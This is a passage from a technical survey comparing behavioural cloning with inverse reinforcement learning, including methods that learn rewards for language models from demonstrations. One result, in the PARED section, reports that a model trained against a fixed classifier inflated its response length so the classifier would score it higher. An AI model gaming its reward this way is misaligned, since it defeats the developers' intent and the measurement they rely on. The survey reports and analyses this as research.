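With a sparse reward, a typical problem has at most about ten rewarding state–action pairs, and one wrong action can take the learner far from them. The path matters even more when the reward depends only on the state, because actions then affect the reward only through the states they lead to. Piot and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and note that no theorem supports it.

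The inverse methods had a large advantage in all of these tests because their rewards were optimised by an exact planner that knew all the transition probabilities. The clone had a separate score for each action in each state, so it had no data for states the expert never visited, and the evaluation gave those states the same weight as the others. A planner can steer from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one even if the learned reward is poor. Separating the value of the reward from the value of the planner would require giving the clone a planner too, for example by planning with its log-probabilities as the reward.

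In the perturbed problems, the planner also knew the new probabilities. This seems less unfair, since a cloned policy could not use them even if it had them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes a similar point with a clone that acts at random in states the expert never visited. In a new environment, the clone's behaviour can be meaningless and may violate any new constraints.

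The study shows that a learned reward can be valuable when an accurate model of the environment is available. The advantage can disappear without one, as it did for SCIRL in the expert-only tests of RCAL.

### When does cloning suffice?

Later theory has strengthened the case for cloning in the original environment. The bound above grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), which acts as the length of the task. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the range of the total reward and the other from the number of chances to make a mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the second factor is often unnecessary.

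They consider tasks with H steps and a total reward between 0 and R. The clone is the policy in some set Π that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest likelihood. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and its policy belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1−δ

expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of expert trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The length H does not appear. An earlier bound, for a clone that minimises the number of wrong actions, is proportional to RH/n. If a task becomes ten times as long but its total reward keeps the same range, the earlier bound grows tenfold and the new one stays the same.

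The proof counts trajectories that contain a mistake, not individual mistakes. A trajectory can lose at most R, however many mistakes it contains. The clone and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whether we follow the expert or the clone. The states the clone reaches afterwards therefore do not make the bound worse. Maximum likelihood works here because it fits the distribution of whole trajectories.

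The result has limits:

- The set Π must contain the expert's policy. If it does not, the length of the task can matter again, depending on how one measures the mismatch.
- The size of Π must not grow with the length of the task. This usually requires one policy for all steps instead of a separate policy for each.
- If the expert's choices are random, the error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

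Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, even a learner that can ask the expert for advice in any state it reaches cannot improve on cloning's dependence on n and H. In their experiments, longer tasks did not make cloning noticeably worse on a walking robot or an Atari game. They did make it worse at closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complicated policy. The clone had the same network architecture as the expert in every test, so the condition on Π held by design.

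This is consistent with the robot experiments in which ML-IRL and other inverse methods far outperformed clones. Those clones learned from only one trajectory (n = 1), and the bound then exceeds R even if Π contains only two policies. The theory also applies only to policies compared in the same environment, so it does not cover the perturbed Garnets.

### Sample sizes in theory

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how many expert trajectories the methods need to reach an error of ε. The table leaves out constants, the length of the task and the complexity of the policies or rewards. OPT-AIL and Dually Regularized AIL are adversarial methods, which, like GAIL, train a reward to separate the expert from the learner.

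| Method | Error measured | Expert trajectories | Episodes in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | Loss of true reward | 1/ε | None |
| Cloning, any expert | Loss of true reward | 1/ε² | None |
| Min-max inverse reinforcement learning, linear rewards | Excess Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1/ε | None, but it must solve the forward problem |
| OPT-AIL | Loss of true reward | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
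| Dually Regularized AIL | Gap in an objective with penalties on policy and reward | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The exponents are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the errors are in different units. By a standard inequality, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 between the expert's and the learner's trajectories guarantees only that the loss is at most about 7% of the range of total reward. The gap in the last row includes the penalties, so a small gap does not ensure an equally small loss of true reward. Zhou and colleagues say that the differences between the objectives are essential to interpreting the comparison. They also acknowledge that cloning's success without interaction rules out a general claim that interaction is necessary.

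The methods also differ in what makes a problem hard. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that its adversarial method needs on the order of 1/ε trajectories in deterministic systems and 1/ε² in random ones. For cloning, the expert's randomness matters rather than the system's. The number of trajectories needed also depends on the size of the set of candidate rewards for the adversarial method, and on the set of candidate policies for cloning.

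Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe another possible advantage of inverse methods. If the true reward is among the candidates, the min-max game directly limits the loss of true reward, and the learner does not have to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of trajectories. Suppose an expert driver habitually changes lanes on an empty road, and no candidate reward depends on the lane. A clone uses data to learn this habit, whereas an inverse method can ignore it.

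The choice between cloning and inverse methods therefore depends on what the result is for. Cloning is a strong default for reproducing behaviour in the same environment, given enough demonstrations, but it cannot show what people want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel behaviour models, says that cloning should not be used for welfare analysis because it does not recover a reward. It adds that a learned reward transfers to a new city only if it captures a stable preference rather than local effects such as congestion or sensor errors. The review recommends testing this in several environments and reporting which differences in reward the data identify.

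### What can be compared across papers

The evidence does not support a single ranking of the methods. Early tests of SCIRL and CSI compare them mainly with cloning, Abbeel and Ng's projection method and relative entropy. The main experiments on ML-IRL compare it with cloning and adversarial methods, and those on GenPQR compare it with DeepPQR and AIRL. Few studies test SCIRL or CSI against a modern likelihood or adversarial method on the same tasks. The tests of SCIRL and CSI against relative entropy are still the closest to a direct comparison between the classification and likelihood families, but relative entropy uses an older model of the expert with known faults.

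Most of these papers include cloning, but the clones differ too much to serve as a common baseline. The clone was a table with a separate entry for each state and action in the Garnet study, a support vector machine on the mountain car, and a neural network on the simulated robots. A method that beats one of these clones by a wide margin might not beat another.

The methods' inputs also differ. SCIRL's best results come from planners that were given the transition probabilities, while ML-IRL's come from training in a simulator. The experts can differ even on nominally the same task, as they did in the comparison of ML-IRL and IQ-Learn on the Ant. GenPQR's experiments measure the error in the reward itself, under a normalisation that holds by construction, whereas most of the robot experiments measure the return of a policy. A method can score well on one kind of measure and poorly on another.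 IQ-Learn's rewards, for example, correlated closely with the true ones on one robot but failed the transfer test on another.

A fair test would give every method the same demonstrations and the same additional transitions, then pass all the rewards to the same planner. It would include the log-probabilities of a behavior-cloned policy as one of the rewards, to show how much the planner contributes by itself. It would also score each reward under several changes to the dynamics, because many bad rewards look perfect when the dynamics stay the same.

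Until someone runs such a test, comparing the methods' requirements and weaknesses is safer than relying on the published scores. The computation listed in the table below covers only learning the reward or policy. With SCIRL, CSI, relative entropy and GenPQR, a user who wants a policy that optimises the learned reward must still solve a forward problem afterwards.

| Method | Computing cost | Data needs | Guarantee | Known failures |
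|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | One supervised fit | Expert's states and actions | Limited loss of true reward if the clone is accurate | Gives no account of what the expert wants; cannot adapt to new dynamics |
| SCIRL | One estimate of feature expectations and one classifier | Expert data, plus a model, simulator or other transitions unless it uses the shortcut | Expert nearly optimal under the learned reward | The shortcut can return a constant reward |
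| CSI | One classifier and one regression | Expert data, plus transitions for other actions | Expert nearly optimal under the learned reward | The reward can merely restate the policy |
| RCAL | One non-convex fit, with no planning | Expert data, plus transitions for other actions | At best a local minimum of its loss | Gains little from expert-only data; assumes a sparse reward |
| Relative entropy | Repeated reweighting of the same trajectories | Expert data, plus random trajectories that reach the important states | Feature totals within a set tolerance of the expert's | Treats luck as choice; fails if the random trajectories miss the goal |
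| Maximum causal entropy | One forward problem per gradient step | Expert's feature totals and the dynamics | The fitted softmax policy earns as much as the expert if the reward is linear in the features | Mistakes luck for preference in small samples |
| ML-IRL | One policy step per reward step | Few expert trajectories, plus a simulator or a learned model | Reaches a point where the gradient is small; near the best fit for linear rewards | Mistakes luck for preference in small samples |
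| Bayesian | One forward problem per sampled reward | Can be few demonstrations, but needs the dynamics | Correct uncertainty if the prior and the model of the expert are right | Too slow for large problems; ignores future randomness in the expert's choices |
| GAIL | Alternating classifier and reinforcement learning steps | Few expert trajectories and a simulator | At the ideal solution, the learner behaves like the expert | Unstable training; no usable reward |
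| AIRL | Alternating classifier and reinforcement learning steps | Few expert trajectories and a simulator | Recovers a state-only reward under deterministic, suitably linked transitions | Unstable training; unreliable if the reward depends on actions |
| IQ-Learn | One search over Q-functions | Expert transitions; practice in the environment is optional | Concave objective in Q | Rewards fail when the dynamics change |
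| GenPQR | One classifier and repeated regressions | Transitions that cover the actions in the normalisation | Recovers the true reward if the expert is softmax and the normalisation is true | Inaccurate for nearly deterministic experts |

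## Can these methods learn rewards for language models?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on vast amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of good responses to prompts. Both steps are behavioural cloning. Later training often uses a reward, which developers usually fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. These comparisons are expensive to collect, so researchers have asked whether they could also learn a reward from demonstrations.

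### Text as a decision process

Writing can be treated as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition appends the token to the text, so it is deterministic and known, and only the reward is unknown. The discount factor is usually 1, because every text ends.

Each state in this MDP has exactly one history, so the states form a tree. Actions have deterministic outcomes, so maximum likelihood and the min-max game agree. The dynamics never change, so a reward cannot fail as CSI's did when somebody swapped the controls, but there is also no second set of dynamics to help identify the reward. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state does not identify it either. Two texts are linked, in Cao and colleagues' sense, only if they differ in just their last token, so no chain of links connects texts of different lengths.

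For a softmax expert with temperature 1, the reward of a token is log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). Over a whole response y to a prompt x, the intermediate values cancel. If the value is zero once the text has ended, the total reward is

log π(y|x) + V(x)

The second term depends only on the prompt, so every reward that explains the expert's writing ranks the responses to a given prompt in the same order, by how likely the expert is to write them. These rewards can differ only in how they divide the total among the tokens and in how they compare responses to different prompts.

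### Reading the reward from the scores

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) take this reward directly from a trained model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training maximises the log-probability of the recorded tokens, which is also the objective of IQ-Learn without its penalty on rewards. The logits therefore qualify as soft Q-values, and the soft version of the reversed Bellman equation turns them into a reward for each token. Li, Xu and colleagues call this the endogenous reward, and it needs no further training.

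As with CSI, training does not determine the offsets between states, so the reward of a single token is partly arbitrary. The arbitrary part cancels when we compare complete responses to the same prompt.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested such comparisons on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, the endogenous reward picked the better response 70.2% of the time. The best of three other ways of using the same model as a judge scored 64.6%, and the best of four reward models trained on preferences scored 70.1%. The endogenous reward's strong average comes mainly from chat, where it scored 84.7% and the best preference-trained model scored 71.2%. It trailed the best preference-trained models in mathematics (56.7% against 62.1%), code (53.2% against 59.4%) and safety (91.2% against 95.7%). Because developers often train instruction-tuned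 models like this one on preferences as well as demonstrations, the test does not show that demonstrations alone would be enough.

The reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. On pairs that test academic preferences, its accuracy was 77% when the prompt described an academic setting and 30% when it described entertainment.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward predicts preferences nearly as well as the true reward if the model is close enough to the expert. The error in a predicted preference is at most αHε/2, where α is the temperature, H is the length of the response, and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1 and an ε of only 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens, so it guarantees nothing for responses that long or longer.

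### Does the reward contain anything new?

The obvious objection is that a reward computed from a policy cannot contain information that the policy lacks. The clone is already optimal for this reward at the temperature used to compute it. Reinforcement learning can change the clone only by using a lower temperature, which concentrates probability on the responses that were already most likely.

Maximising the total reward may or may not be an improvement on cloning the experts. Suppose experts answer a question "Yes, always" 30% of the time, "Yes, sometimes" 30% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. A perfect clone does the same. A policy that maximises the total reward always answers "No", although 60% of the experts' answers begin with "Yes", because those answers are split between two wordings.

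Li, Xu and colleagues nevertheless prove a better bound for the policy trained on the endogenous reward than for the clone. In their analysis, the clone's loss of true reward grows at most with the square of the response length, and the trained policy's loss grows at most in proportion to the length. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the trained policy is better. The squared bound also depends on how the clone's error is measured. Foster and colleagues' bound for a clone trained by maximum likelihood is also proportional to the length when the total reward can be as large as the length, as it can here.

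A perfect clone earns the same reward as the expert. The trained policy earns more than both because it always gives the response with the highest reward, which the expert gives more often than any other but not always. This is a real improvement only if the expert's other responses are mistakes.

Some of the variation in a language model's output is clearly error. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In one example, the original model's solution turned into nonsense and Python code partway through, while the trained model's was short and clear. They did not test whether sampling from the original model at a lower temperature would have achieved the same improvement. They also point out that repeating the process would bring no further benefit, because the new policy is already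 optimal for its own reward.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal training data among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward. But much of the text on the web does not come from experts, and a misconception that many people repeat gets a high reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the same identity and describes the reward in a pretrained model as characterising the logical consistency of its data, but the identity shows only that the reward reflects how often people write something. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training on this reward could amplify a model's existing biases.

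### Adding the model's own text

Methods that compare demonstrations with the model's own output can avoid the objection, because that output includes the model's mistakes. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adapts IQ-Learn to fine-tuning by adding its penalty on squared implied rewards to the ordinary training loss. As with RCAL, a penalty that covers only demonstrations may add nothing, because in a tree some choice of state values always makes every implied reward zero. Such a penalty matters only if something fixes the value at the end of the text, or if the network cannot represent those state values.

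Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned a PaLM2 model and T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, mathematics and translation. Using only demonstrations, IQ-Learn gave small gains in task performance and larger gains in output diversity. On the smallest summarisation data sets, ordinary fine-tuning overfitted and IQ-Learn did not. IQ-Learn also adds fairly little computing time, with each update of the largest T5 model taking 1.36 seconds instead of 1.03.

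To test the rewards, Wulfmeier and colleagues used a version that mixes some of the model's own outputs into the training data. They measured the rank correlation between each output's total reward and its score on a standard metric for the task.

| Task | Score | IQ-Learn | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Word overlap with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Phrase overlap with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
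| Mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the model's own outputs were important for consistent correlations. Ordinary fine-tuning gave near-zero correlations, while the endogenous reward was 70% accurate on RM-Bench. The results probably differ because Wulfmeier and colleagues pooled responses to different prompts, whose rewards include the arbitrary term V(x), whereas RM-Bench compares responses to the same prompt.

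The outputs improved the policy much less than they improved the reward. In a test on mathematics with a small T5 model, they made the solutions more diverse but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model cannot delete what it has written, whereas agents in other tasks can learn to return to familiar states after a mistake.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply the approach of ML-IRL to whole responses. They look for the reward r(x,y) that makes the demonstrations most likely, assuming that the policy is

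π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

where π_ref is the model before training and β determines how strongly the policy stays close to it. Their first algorithm, RFT, alternates between reward and policy as ML-IRL does, comparing each demonstrated response with one that the current policy generates. The second algorithm, IRFT, has no separate reward model. It treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward and updates the policy directly.

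*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes this kind of problem as ordinary fine-tuning with the constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be any function, the constraint excludes practically nothing, because the reward β log(π/π_ref) makes any policy π optimal. Maximising the likelihood then produces the clone again. Getting a different result requires limiting the reward or the amount of training. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, of which the demonstrations contain only one. Fine-tuning gives that response a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and 3β, their method gives it about 0.91, and the other two responses share the rest.

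The best evidence that RFT and IRFT improve on ordinary fine-tuning comes from a test on responses the models had not seen. The researchers trained the models on only the preferred responses from a set of human comparisons. On test prompts, ordinary fine-tuning gave the rejected responses a higher average log-probability than the preferred ones, while RFT and IRFT did the reverse.

The gains on general benchmarks are modest. IRFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests from 59.48% to 61.03%. SPIN, an earlier method that Li, Li and colleagues show to be a special case of IRFT, reached 61.02%. RFT takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, plus the time to generate the responses.

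### Comparing two stages of training

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, found another source of information in the training process itself. They prove, as Li, Xu and colleagues did, that fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn. But they do not use the log-probability alone as the reward, because every token then costs something and short responses win. For example, a 50-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9 gets a total of −5.3, and a 5-token response with probabilities of 0.5 gets −3.5. Their reward is instead

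log π_full(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The reward favours tokens that became more probable in the second half. Suppose the probability of one token rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of the only alternative fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The alternative is still more probable, but its reward is −0.29 and that of the first token is 0.69. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction in which the demonstrations were already moving it.

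They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each on this reward using the same prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's responses from before and after the reward training. The table shows the win rates of the later responses on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where 50% means no change.

| Model | Log-probability alone | Relative to the halfway copy |
|---|---|---|
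| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.9% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.1% | 58.9% |

The middle column supports the objection, since the log-probability alone made all four models slightly or clearly worse. The last column shows that demonstrations can still contain a useful signal after fine-tuning. However, the proof does not explain this success, because subtracting the second log-probability is not potential-based shaping and so changes which responses are best.

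### Checking answers and choosing features

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted adversarial methods to step-by-step reasoning. A classifier that separates expert solutions from the model's own could simply learn to recognise the expert's style. To prevent this, they also count any model solution that reaches the expert's final answer as a good example. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with errors added.

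Training with the resulting reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and data set, counting the best of three versions of the reward each time. Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning. With the most detailed version, which rewards every token separately, it answered only 38.4% correctly. Using the reward to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The reward clearly contains information that the clone lacks, but much of it probably comes from checking the model's answers against the expert's.

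In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) return to rewards based on a few interpretable features. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers that represent its helpfulness and harmlessness (as rated by another language model), its topics and its length. A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's responses using these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the log-probability the classifier assigns to the response being a demonstration.

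PARED was tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 had written for adults and children. Another language model judged the results. The model with fine-tuning alone beat the original in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. The table shows the win rate after further training with PARED.

| Classifier | With the length feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first fit | 58.1% | 83.7% |
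| Refitted as the model changes | 85.8% | 84.6% |

With a fixed classifier, the model learned to write longer responses, and their average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The classifier eventually rated most of them as more expert-like than the demonstrations. Refitting the classifier prevented this, but leaving out the length feature worked almost as well. Because the features have names, the problem was visible in the classifier's weights.

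Some of PARED's information comes from the model that rates helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the average of those two ratings, without a classifier, reached only 73.8%, so the demonstrations added information about how to weigh the features. But with a Gemma model, the ratings alone did better, at 75.9% against 61.8% for PARED. Wiliński and colleagues also note that the reward weakens as the model approaches the demonstrations, because the classifier has fewer differences to detect. GAIL's classifier has the same limitation.

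### Inferring what a model was trained for

The expert can also be a language model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward behind models trained with reinforcement learning. To have a known reward to compare against, they first trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from the original model and fitted a reward to score the non-toxic output higher. The reward is linear in the model's internal representation of the text, and the loss gives more weight to pairs where the toxic output scores higher.

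The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the share of toxic responses to a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, neither reward changed the share much. When the original reinforcement learning had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model raised the share to 16.5%.

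These results show that this kind of reward can be good enough to reuse, but they are weaker evidence that it can reveal an unknown goal. The researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so the method could succeed by learning to recognise toxic language. An auditor who did not know what a model's developers had rewarded would have to guess which property to test.

Joselowitz and colleagues also encountered the familiar ambiguity. Of 60 rewards saved during one run, they show eight that classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different values. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as an advantage, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know how much else the model would give up to avoid a toxic sentence, because the eight rewards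 imply different answers.
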